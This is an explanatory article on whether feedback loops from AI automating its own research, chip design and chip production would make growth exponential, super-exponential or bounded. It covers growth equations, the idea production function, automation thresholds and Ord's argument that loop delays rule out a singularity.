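# Will AI growth accelerate or stay exponential? Feedback loops, limiting inputs and the timescale to transformative AI

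## Exponential and faster-than-exponential growth: what is in dispute

Engineers increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to write software for new AI models and to help design the chips they run on, and the money AI earns pays for more chips. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how these feedback loops will affect growth. Some expect AI capability, and perhaps economic output, to grow at an ever rising rate. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, found that this happens in their model once the loops outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors sent growth towards infinity within six years. Others expect the growth rate to rise and then hold steady. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*,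 considers this plausible because each cycle of a loop takes some minimum time. A third group expects growth to stay near its present trend for decades. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, defend this view with a model that treats the economy as a set of tasks, in which those that machines do badly ("weak links") hold back the rest.

When transformative AI arrives depends partly on whether AI growth accelerates or stays exponential. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2026) studies a strong version, in which machines can do essentially all work.

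### The growth equation

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate itself rises, so the doublings get shorter. The human population grew this way for much of history. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the doubling from 200 million to 400 million at about 1,100 years, and the next four doublings at 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth that would reach infinity at a finite date if its equation held forever. Mathematicians call such a point a "singularity".

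A single equation can produce exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and growth that slows down:

rate of change of A = k × A^p

A is the level of whatever is growing, such as the capability of AI systems. The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent p measures how strongly the present level feeds further growth. When p is 1, a doubling of A doubles the yearly gain, so the percentage rate stays the same and growth is exponential. When p is above 1, a doubling of A more than doubles the gain, and growth is hyperbolic. Below 1 the gain lags behind and the percentage rate falls. (Ord writes this exponent as r, a letter that much of the literature keeps for the returns to research, defined below.)

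Suppose that A starts at 1 and that k is 0.693 a year, the value at which exponential growth doubles once a year.

| Years elapsed | A at p = 0.8 | A at p = 1 | A at p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 8 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 32 | 367 |
| 7 | 29.7 | 128 | more than 40 million |
| about 7.2 | 32 | about 148 | infinite |

At p = 1.2, the first doubling takes about 11 months and each later one takes 13% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.2 years. At p = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. After one year, the three curves are still almost impossible to tell apart. This makes p hard to estimate from data because, as Ord warns, measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy, and a process near the borderline could fall on either side of it.

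Nobody seriously expects growth to reach a literal infinity. Exponential equations also give absurd results if run for long enough. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of bacteria that double every 20 minutes, which would match the mass of the Earth in two days if nothing checked them. Biologists still use the equation for the period before the food runs out. Ord defends hyperbolic models on the same ground. Capability may well level off, but if it does so many orders of magnitude above the starting point, a hyperbola could describe a very large range of capability even if it fit for only a short time.

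Because the equation allows only powers of A, every super-exponential path it produces is also hyperbolic. Other equations allow super-exponential growth that is not hyperbolic. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the growth rate would rise without limit, but the measure would still be finite at every date. Rising growth rates alone are therefore evidence of super-exponential growth but not of a singularity.

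### The idea production function

Where does p come from? Many recent models of AI progress take their answer from the economics of research, and in particular from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. In the earlier model of the economist Paul Romer, the growth rate of technology was proportional to the amount of research. But the number of researchers had risen greatly over the twentieth century and economic growth had not sped up. Jones therefore proposed a different equation for the yearly flow of new ideas, now known as the idea production function:

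new ideas = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour, A is the stock of ideas (or the level of technology), and delta (δ) is a constant for researchers' productivity. Lambda (λ) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas in a year; if it is 0.5, they find only 41% more, because some are working towards the same discovery. Beta (β) is the net effect of past discoveries, which can make researchers more productive but also use up the easy finds. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) compares the second effect to fishing in a pond with a limited stock. When β is above zero, ideas get harder to find, and a fixed group of researchers makes smaller and smaller percentage gains.

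With a constant research workforce, p equals 1 − β and growth slows down. For technology to keep growing exponentially, the workforce has to grow fast enough for L^λ to rise in proportion to A^β. If research effort grows by 1% a year, technology growth settles at λ/β percent a year. This ratio is the returns to research, r, meaning the percentage gain in technology from 1% more cumulative research effort.

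The values differ widely between fields. Jones reports estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who compared research effort with results. The density of transistors on computer chips grew by a steady 35% a year for decades, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. That implies a β of about 0.2 and so, if λ is 1, an r of about 5. For the US economy as a whole, β is about 3, which makes r roughly one third. For corn and soybeans, β is as high as 6 or 7.

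All of these figures describe human research. Explaining what changes when AI does the research requires two more terms. Compute is the computing power companies use to train models, run them or run research experiments. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given capability, relative to an earlier date. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that it improved by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, based on the compute needed for training a model to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019.

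Now let A stand for efficiency, and suppose that AI does all the research. The supply of research labour is then compute multiplied by A, since doubling the efficiency lets the same chips do the work of twice as many automated researchers. Ord puts this product in place of L, holds compute fixed, and gets a growth equation of the original form with

p = 1 + λ − β

The exponent is above one exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when r is greater than one. If λ is 0.6, a β of 0.4 gives the hyperbolic curve in the table (r = 1.5) and a β of 0.8 gives the slowing one (r = 0.75). Jones introduced the equation to explain why more researchers had not brought faster growth, but it also permits explosive growth once technology itself provides the researchers.

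This result calls for some caution, because more labour is not the same as better labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore models capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, separately from efficiency, the research output per unit of compute. Ord also notes that the equation describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, but he concludes that the model may be something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

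Growth theorists disagree about the idea production function. Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes a school, about as prominent as Jones's, which holds that a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing exponentially. It explains why growth has not sped up by arguing that a larger population develops a wider range of products, leaving research effort per product unchanged. In one version, there is a maximum rate at which research can improve any given product, and full automation still makes growth super-exponential but does not lead to a singularity. Trammell finds Jones's approach more convincing, but worries that forecasts of AI's effects have relied on it almost exclusively.

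### Elasticities and the strength of a loop

AI development is more complicated than the equation above. Economists break it into links and give each link an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues show how to combine these elasticities.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the capability of AI models by 0.8%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the yearly flow of algorithmic improvements by 0.5%. Multiplying the two effects gives this loop a strength of 0.4. Suppose also that existing algorithms directly help researchers to find new ones, with an elasticity of 0.5. Adding the two loops gives 0.9, and this total is the exponent p discussed earlier. At 0.9, growth fades unless something outside the loops, such as hiring or chip purchases,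 sustains it. At exactly one, growth is exponential. If AI became more useful in research and the 0.5 for capability rose to 0.8, the total would be 1.14 and growth would accelerate without outside help.

A feedback loop does not by itself show that growth will accelerate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, yet chip density grew at a steady rate and needed ever more researchers to keep growing. For AI, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish a software loop, in which AI improves algorithms; a chip-technology loop, in which it improves chip designs and manufacturing processes; and a chip-production loop, in which AI and robots build more factories and chips. When algorithms and chips both accumulate, the total strength of the feedback is no longer a simple sum. Davidson,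 Halperin and colleagues calculate it with matrix algebra, and the threshold for faster-than-exponential growth is still one.

Elasticities can also change as growth proceeds, often because of a binding constraint, which is an input whose slow growth limits the growth of the whole. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that depends on two processes, whose compute requirements add together. Suppose each process needs one unit of compute, and AI cuts the first one's requirement to a tenth. The total falls from 2 units to 1.1, and it would fall only to 1 even if the first process needed no compute at all. Further improvements to the first process therefore achieve almost nothing, and the feedback loop that runs through it becomes very weak. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, in which growth accelerates for a while and then stalls unless AI starts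 to improve the second process as well.

### Shape and timescale

The shape of a growth curve does not by itself determine its timescale, meaning how soon it reaches a given level. In the growth equation, p determines the shape, while the timescale depends on both p and k. Reducing k to a tenth of its value in the worked example moves the singularity at p = 1.2 from about 7 years away to 72. With k at ten times its original value and p = 1, exponential growth reaches 148 in under nine months, while the hyperbolic curve with the original k takes about four and a half years to reach that level.

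Faster progress can therefore matter a great deal even if the growth curve keeps the same shape. Ord considers the case in which automation makes research follow the same path it would under humans, but ten times as fast. Each year would then bring a decade's worth of progress and many of the dangers that people associate with an intelligence explosion.

Explosive growth can also be very far off. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites figures from Jones and Tonetti's paper that put the gain in output by 2040 at only 4%, with signs of explosive growth perhaps appearing in the twenty-second century. The corresponding figure in the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues is six years, so much of the disagreement appears to be about timing. The timing seems to depend on how quickly machines take over the tasks that hold everything else back, or "weak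 links". Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), argues that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of these, which delays the large gains. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if tasks are automated fast enough. These two claims are compatible, and choosing between the dates requires an estimate of how fast automation will spread from one task to the next.

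## The case that feedback loops would make growth accelerate

The argument goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be "the last invention that man need ever make". Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes the passage in full.

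Good gave no equation and did not specify how much each machine would improve on the one before. If every improvement were half the size of the last, they would add up to only twice the first. Later writers have therefore focused on how large each improvement is and how long it takes.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, worked out an early numerical version of this argument, which Ord retells in simplified form. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while human engineers do the work, and AI takes over after the first doubling. The AI engineers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, then three months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so speed reaches infinity at the end of year 4. In the growth equation, this is the case p = 2, where doubling A quadruples the yearly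 gain.

In the original calculation, the timing also depends on spending. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that the halving time would drop to two years once artificial researchers matched the human computer science community in number. After that, progress would depend on how much people spent on further machines. If each year's budget could buy, at the starting price, as much capacity as the whole human community had, Solomonoff's equations reached infinity after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget, they took about 11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5. Cutting spending by a factor of 100 therefore made the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices made up for most of the lost spending.

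Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He instead estimated growth by a factor of at least 100 over the 11 years of his middle case. The assumption that worried him most was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. Until then, that decline had required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits.

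His equations have no term for ideas getting harder to find. In them, a research community of constant size cuts costs at a constant percentage rate, which means β is zero in the idea production function. Jones's figures for chips imply a β of about 0.2, but this changes the result only modestly. With λ equal to 1, p falls from 2 to 1.8. Each doubling then takes 57% as long as the last, and the simplified series ends after 4.7 years instead of 4.

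Solomonoff himself thought his model erred in the other direction. In an afterthought to the essay, he argued that a machine with n times the processing capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share ideas far more fully than human colleagues can by talking. That would put λ above 1, whereas in Jones's framework it is at most 1.

### Why software might be enough

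Modern versions of the argument usually start with software, since a better algorithm needs no new factory. They put AI labour, which is compute (C) times algorithmic efficiency (A), in place of human labour in the idea production function:

new ideas = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

The exponent on A is above one exactly when r is above one, and compute appears only in the constant. With λ at 0.6, ten times as many chips would make progress about four times as fast at any given level of A, but p would stay the same. Growth can therefore be hyperbolic even if the number of chips stays fixed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this case a "software-only singularity", which is Davidson's term.

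According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the condition is met if doubling the research effort on algorithms, while the number of chips stays constant, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If so, each doubling of the digital workforce makes the next one possible.

The case for acceleration is about what happens after the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI. Existing data centres could run the equivalent of millions of engineers, if models were good enough to do the work. Replacing a small workforce with a huge one would speed up research whatever the value of r, but Forethought points out that progress could then slow down again if the loop were too weak.

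The further r is above one, the more strongly growth accelerates. Forethought, a research institute based in Oxford, cites an estimate by Davidson and Houlden of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If λ is 0.6, an r of 1.2 gives a p of 1.1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 7% less time than the last, and the singularity arrives after 15 times the length of the first doubling. At the top of the range, p is about 1.43, each doubling takes 26% less time than the last, and the singularity arrives after about four times the length of the first doubling. At the bottom of the range, growth does not accelerate.

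People who take the software loop seriously do not necessarily expect anything near a singularity. According to 80,000 Hours, Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one year, and could compress ten. In a survey reported in DeepMind's paper, the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after machines reach a high, broadly human level of intelligence.

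The derivation assumes that λ stays constant. With λ at 0.6, a millionfold increase in researchers raises the flow of ideas about 4,000-fold, although nobody has ever observed research on anything like that scale. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this extrapolation is implausible. More researchers help only as long as the work divides into useful tasks that they can do at the same time and then recombine. Epoch AI still considers a technological explosion probable if machines take over research, so its objection is mainly to the usual evidence and to the timing. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) points out that a deterministic equation of this kind, which leaves out noise, does not show how uncertain the predicted date is or how early an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth.

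### Three loops and three kinds of explosion

If r for software is 0.8, the software loop alone would not keep progress accelerating. Progress could still accelerate, though, because AI can also improve chips and help make more of them. Forethought's essay, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion by how many of these loops are needed to keep progress accelerating.

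In a software intelligence explosion, AI replaces the technical staff of AI companies, and better algorithms alone are enough to accelerate progress. In an AI-technology explosion, AI also takes over research at chip designers such as NVIDIA, manufacturers such as TSMC, and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. The same number of factories then produces better chips. A full-stack explosion also needs robots to mine the materials and build and run the factories.

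The essay predicts that AI will automate AI research first, then the development of chip technology, then the building of factories. AI research comes first because AI companies can observe their own researchers and generate training data from their work. Chip technology is harder to automate because much of the industry's knowledge passes from master to apprentice, and testing a new process requires physical experiments. Building factories requires advanced robotics, which has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress.

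| Kind of explosion | Main delay in the newest loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train new models | about 50% | 10^12 |
| AI-technology | Many months, to fit out factories and print chips | about 75% | 10^18 |
| Full-stack | Years, to build new factories | about 90% | 10^23 |

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. The last column gives Forethought's estimate of the room left before physical limits, and the full-stack figure assumes that all the energy comes from Earth. On recent trends, the 10^12 for software would equal about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The chances of acceleration apply once AI does all the relevant work, and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. Forethought calls these numbers, which rest more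 on judgement than on measurement, "very rough".

The evidence for the chip-technology loop comes from the long record of improvements in computer hardware. Each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, a 32-fold gain. This r of 5 could be much too high and the loop could still sustain acceleration. Forethought expects r to be lower for AI, because AI would supply the thinking but not the laboratories and test equipment, and because chips will eventually approach physical limits. It still gives this loop a 65% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself.

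Chip production needs a different argument, because building a second factory does not require a new idea. If robots can do all the work, twice as many robots and factories can build twice as many in the same time, which economists call constant returns to scale. By itself, this makes p exactly one, so growth is exponential, although possibly much faster than today's. 80,000 Hours cites a model by the research group Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each would raise economic growth to 30% a year. If the robots also improved robot technology, even slightly, p would rise above one, but scarce minerals would lower it. Forethought expects innovation to make up for the scarcity, as it has in the past, and puts the chance that this loop alone can sustain acceleration at 80%.

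The loops are more likely to accelerate growth together than any of them is alone, because the supply of AI labour is the product of software efficiency, the performance of each chip and the number of chips. A gain in any of these provides more labour for all the research. Suppose that r is 0.6 for both software and chip technology, and that AI does the research in both fields. If AI worked only on software, 1% more AI labour would make software 0.6% better, which would add another 0.6% to AI labour, then 0.36%, with each round smaller than the last. If it works on both, the same 1% improves software by 0.6% and chips by 0.6%. Together these add 1.2% to the supply of AI labour, which is more than the initial 1%, so each further round is larger.

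The loops could also take over from one another. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, a rapid software explosion raises effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows, and the hardware loops start a new acceleration later. In another, neither software nor chip technology is enough to cause an explosion, and a full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of progress in 2020–2024 but speeds up until effective compute doubles within months. Growth would eventually be super-exponential, but it might look normal for years.

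80,000 Hours finds that people who expect acceleration tend to fall into two camps. Those with a background in mathematics, philosophy or computer science more often emphasise algorithms and expect an explosion lasting 3 to 12 months. Economists more often emphasise chips and robots and expect a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence stronger for the hardware loop than for the algorithmic one.

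### The condition for explosive growth

The most general version of the argument so far comes from Davidson and three economists, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, in Working Paper 35155 of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), published in April 2026. (Korinek did this research at the University of Virginia and has since joined the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic.) Earlier economists had reduced the question to a single parameter like p. Davidson and colleagues instead model a network of sectors, in which progress in one can raise the productivity of research in the others.

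The smallest such network has two technologies, which could be software and chips. Diminishing returns slow each technology as it advances, while spillovers from the other speed it up. Growth becomes explosive when the product of the two spillovers exceeds the product of the two rates of diminishing returns. The loop passes through both technologies, so a strong spillover in one direction can make up for a weak one in the other.

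The example with an r of 0.6 in both fields fits this rule. If λ is 1, β is 1.67. Better software enlarges the AI workforce that studies software, which offsets 1 of the 1.67 and leaves a drag of 0.67. The same calculation applies to chips. The spillover is 1 in each direction, because chips that are 1% better add 1% to the software workforce, and software that is 1% better adds 1% to the chip workforce. The product of the spillovers is 1, which exceeds the drags' product of 0.44, so growth explodes. With an r of 0.4, the remaining drag is 1.5 in each field. The drags' product is then 2.25, which exceeds the spillovers' product of 1, so growth does not explode.

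The full model adds the rest of the economy. Research then has a second source of growth besides technology, since higher output pays for more chips and more research. Growth becomes explosive when

fY + fS × rS + fH × rH + fA × rA / (1 − α) > 1

Each f is the share of human tasks that AI has taken over: fY in producing goods and services, fS in software research, fH in hardware research and fA in all other research. The r values are the returns to research in those fields. Alpha (α) is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, so 1 − α is labour's share.

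To see where the terms come from, suppose the supply of AI labour rises by 1%. If AI does a fraction fS of software research, research effort rises by fS percent and software improves by fS × rS percent, which raises the supply of AI labour by the same percentage. Hardware works the same way. General research raises output by making the whole economy more productive. People save part of the extra output and invest it in buildings and machines, which raise output further. With labour's share at 0.6, these rounds of investment multiply the original gain by 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

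The term for goods and services has no such factor, because two effects cancel. AI that does a fraction fY of the work directly raises output by only 0.6 × fY percent, since labour accounts for only 60% of production. The rounds of investment then multiply this by 1/0.6, which brings it to fY percent. The economy spends part of the extra output on chips, so the supply of AI labour rises in proportion.

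Davidson and colleagues take their r values from earlier studies, including Bloom and colleagues' study for hardware and the wider economy. The values below are rounded.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Returns to research (r) | Loop strength if AI does everything there | Share of tasks that suffices alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | – | 1 | 100% |
| Software research | about 1 | 1 | 100% |
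| Hardware research | about 5 | 5 | 20% |
| General research | 0.32 | 0.53 | Impossible alone |
| All four equally | – | 7.53 | 13% |

If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, the total loop strength is that share multiplied by 7.53, so it reaches one at a share of 13.3%. Automating a fifth of hardware research alone is also enough, because 0.2 × 5 is 1. Automating half of software research and a tenth of hardware research also works, since they contribute 0.5 each. Automating all software research and nothing else only just reaches the threshold if r is 1. This explains why the simulation by Davidson and colleagues adds 5% automation in other sectors, which on these figures raises the total to 1.33.

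A task in hardware research therefore counts five times as much as one in goods production. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the ratio at about ten, which is closer to the ratio between hardware research and general research.

The effects of a loop add up over many rounds, which is why 13% automation leads to an explosion while 8% only doubles the growth rate. At 8%, the total loop strength is about 0.6, so a 1% push from outside the loop, such as growth in the human workforce, produces a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, 0.22% and so on. The sum is 2.5 times the original push. People now do 8% less of the work, so the push is slightly weaker, and growth ends up at about 2.3 times its old rate. This rough calculation comes close to the doubling that Davidson and colleagues report. At 12% automation, the loop strength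 is 0.9 and the same calculation gives growth about nine times as fast. Above 13.3%, each round is larger than the last and the sum has no limit.

An economy could complete most of the automation needed for an explosion and still have fast but exponential growth. Crossing the threshold would not immediately look dramatic either. Davidson and colleagues note that output might take many decades to diverge if the loops were only slightly stronger than necessary.

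### What the 13% depends on

The low threshold depends on an assumption about how easily AI labour can replace human labour. The elasticity of substitution measures this, and the calculation sets it to one, which gives a Cobb-Douglas production function. Combined labour input then scales with the supply of AI labour raised to a fixed power, equal to AI's share of the work, no matter how abundant AI labour becomes. Suppose AI does 13% of the tasks in a sector and its labour supply grows a millionfold, while people do the other 87% as before. The sector's combined labour input grows by a factor of one million to the power 0.13, or about six. Another millionfold increase in AI labour would multiply the input by about six again.

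With an elasticity of 0.5, the same millionfold increase would raise the combined input by only about 15%, and further increases would add nothing noticeable. The human tasks would then be the bottleneck, and the feedback loop through that sector would lose nearly all its strength.

Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI and accept that, with them, a fixed amount of automation would give a boost that trails off. Growth would then explode only if AI kept taking over new tasks fast enough, which is a much more demanding condition than a single threshold of 13%. They describe their result as "a statement about possibility", which leaves open how quickly people can build computing capacity and how soon AI will be able to do further tasks.

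The returns to research are also uncertain, and some matter more than others. Using the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range for software, 0.4, raises the uniform threshold only from 13% to 14%, and using the top lowers it to 10%. For an explosion driven by software alone, the same range includes values that produce rapid acceleration and values that produce none. According to DeepMind's paper, the lack of good estimates for frontier AI is a particular difficulty for this kind of forecast.

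The 13% threshold depends far more on the hardware figure, because hardware supplies two thirds of the total loop strength. If r for hardware were 2.5 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 20%, and if r were 1, it would rise to 28%. One reason to expect a value below the historical one is Forethought's point that AI would replace the researchers and not their equipment. Even 28% is well short of full automation, so the case for acceleration holds under fairly pessimistic estimates of the returns to research, as long as AI labour can substitute for human labour as easily as the model assumes.

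## The case for a faster but bounded rate set by the time round the loop

The growth equation is continuous, so each research gain speeds up further research immediately. Real feedback loops contain delays, because a company has to train a new model before it benefits from a better training method, and a factory has to make new chips before anyone benefits from a better design. In a paper published in August 2026, Ord concluded that progress in an intelligence explosion could still accelerate despite such delays, perhaps enormously, but that a singularity would require the delays to shrink towards zero. Ord considers that very unlikely, and finds it plausible that growth would instead rise to a much higher rate and stay there for a while.

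### Super-exponential growth without a singularity

Even without delays, growth can be faster than exponential and never reach a singularity. To show this, Ord replaces the power of A in the growth equation with any function f:

rate of change of A = f(A)

Growth is super-exponential if the percentage rate, f(A)/A, eventually passes every fixed level. Whether there is also a singularity depends on how long the whole climb takes. At speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the total is

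time to reach infinity = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If this integral converges to a finite value and f stays above zero as A grows, A reaches infinity at that time. For growth with p = 1.2 and k = 0.693, starting from 1, the integral is 1/(0.2 × 0.693), or 7.2 years. For exponential growth it is infinite, because A would have to double infinitely many times and every doubling takes equally long.

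One function between these two cases is A × log(A). Its percentage growth rate is log(A), which rises without limit, but the integral diverges. If A starts at 10 and its rate of change is 0.693 × A × log(A) per year, using the natural logarithm, then A squares itself every year, going from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. Each squaring takes a year, so A is finite at every date. This is double exponential growth, because the exponent itself grows exponentially.

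In practice, a double exponential can stay ahead of hyperbolic growth for years. With the same k and starting value, hyperbolic growth at p = 1.2 reaches only about 380,000 after four years, when the double exponential is at 10^16. The hyperbola becomes infinite less than seven months later, by which time the double exponential has reached about 10^23.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed nearly the same equation two decades earlier, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to the book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. For W, the stock of knowledge about building computers, he therefore preferred W + W × log(W) to a power of W above one. So although he is the writer most closely associated with the word "singularity", he did not expect one in the mathematical sense. The logarithm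 represents a network effect: when the internet doubles in size, it becomes more valuable to each user, but much less than twice as valuable. Kurzweil also thought the data showed the double exponential. By his count, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it, and every year by 2005.

Kurzweil also derives a double exponential without a logarithm. He starts with a loop that would give exponential growth by itself, then lets spending on computing grow exponentially too, so the constant k rises every year. This acceleration ends when budgets stop growing.

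The roboticist Hans Moravec also tried the logarithmic form and noted, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), that it avoids a singularity. Any power of A above one produces a singularity, so the gap between exponential growth and a singularity is very narrow. Growth could fall in this gap if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's output rose with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from one another. But growth would leave the gap if ideas became even slightly harder to find. Delays make the gap much wider, and without them Ord would have treated the whole case as little more than a footnote.

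### Why delays matter

Suppose that AI improves in separate generations, each of which builds the next:

next level = present level + f(present level)

Let f(A) be A², which is Solomonoff's explosive case in the continuous equation. Starting from 1, successive generations reach 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is roughly double exponential, but A is still finite after any number of generations. In the continuous equation, with the same f and starting value, A reaches infinity by the end of the first generation.

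The two versions differ because the continuous one compounds its gains infinitely often. With ordinary interest, this makes only a moderate difference. At 100% a year, a deposit doubles in a year if the bank pays interest annually and grows 2.7-fold if it pays continuously. But when growth is super-exponential, each early gain raises the later growth rate, so continuous compounding can turn a finite result into an infinite one.

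Ord calls the time that one trip round the loop takes the generation time. If it is fixed, or merely has a lower limit, AI can complete only finitely many loops before any given date. Each loop adds a finite amount, so there can be no singularity, no matter how fast the gains grow. If the generation time can shrink without limit, a singularity is possible again. Ord's theorem gives the exact condition:

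A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in A add up to infinity.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many loops finish before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the gains add up to a finite total, A can never pass that total. If the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many loops finish before a certain date and carry A past every finite level.

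Solomonoff's simplified series meets the condition, since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4 years. Loop times that shrink towards zero too slowly do not meet it. For example, if the nth loop takes 1/n as long as the first, the total time is proportional to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which adds up to infinity.

Exceeding one condition does not make up for missing the other. In one of Ord's examples, each loop multiplies A by 2^A, but there is no singularity because the generation times shrink only as 1/n, where n is the number of the loop. In another, each loop adds only 1/n to A, but there is a singularity because the times shrink as 1/n^1.01, which is just fast enough.

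These examples also show that the classification is a poor guide to practical speed. If both processes start at 1, the first passes 10^600 in its fourth loop, by which time the second has roughly tripled. The second reaches its singularity only after about 100 times the length of its first loop. Ord acknowledges that categories defined by behaviour at infinity may not apply neatly to a finite world. For practical purposes, it is more useful to know that the time round the loop limits how fast growth can become.

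Forecasters more often use doubling times, which hide this limit. A loop that doubles capability in one second and a loop that quadruples it in two seconds have the same doubling time. If each loop brings larger gains than the last but always takes three months, the average doubling time falls towards zero, but there is still no singularity.

Real AI development does not divide neatly into generations, since researchers keep improving algorithms while the next model trains. Ord's conclusion also holds in a smooth model, where today's growth depends on the level of AI some fixed time ago. Growth in this model can be super-exponential, but a singularity is still impossible unless the delay shrinks towards zero.

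### A loop that starts at three months

An example with invented numbers shows how much the generation time matters. Suppose each generation of AI is 50% better than the last and takes three months to build. Four generations then fit into a year, and A grows about 5-fold a year (1.5^4).

If each loop is 10% shorter than the one before, the times 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … add up to 3/0.1, or 30 months, so infinitely many generations fit into two and a half years. This corresponds to a p of about 1.26 in the growth equation.

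Finally, suppose the loops shrink in the same way but can never take less than one month. They reach that minimum after eleven generations, 20.6 months from the start. From then on, there are twelve generations a year, so A grows about 130-fold a year (1.5^12).

| Months elapsed | A with loops fixed at 3 months | A with loops 10% shorter each time | A with the same shrinkage and a one-month floor |
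|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 24 | 26 | 440 | 290 |
| 29 | 38 | 430,000 | 2,200 |
| 30 | 58 | infinite | 3,300 |
| 36 | 130 | – | 38,000 |

After a year, each version has completed four generations and A is the same in all three. Even after two years, the floor has made little difference. Someone who measured only A during this period could not tell whether a floor lay ahead.

The final growth rate is very sensitive to the floor. Growth would settle at 11-fold a year with a floor of two months, and at about 38,000-fold a year with a floor of two weeks.

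### Four phases

Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion, if one happened, might look something like the third version in the table, followed by a plateau. It would have four phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth is super-exponential. Once the generation time is close to its floor, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, growth levels off as AI approaches some ceiling.

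The ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence itself. The best possible silicon chip may perform far worse than physics allows, and the best neural network may make poor use of its compute. Training data may also lack what people know but cannot put into words. In the worked example, the fast exponential phase could be fairly short. Growing 130-fold a year, A would pass 10^12, Forethought's rough estimate of the total room for software improvement, less than five years after reaching the floor.

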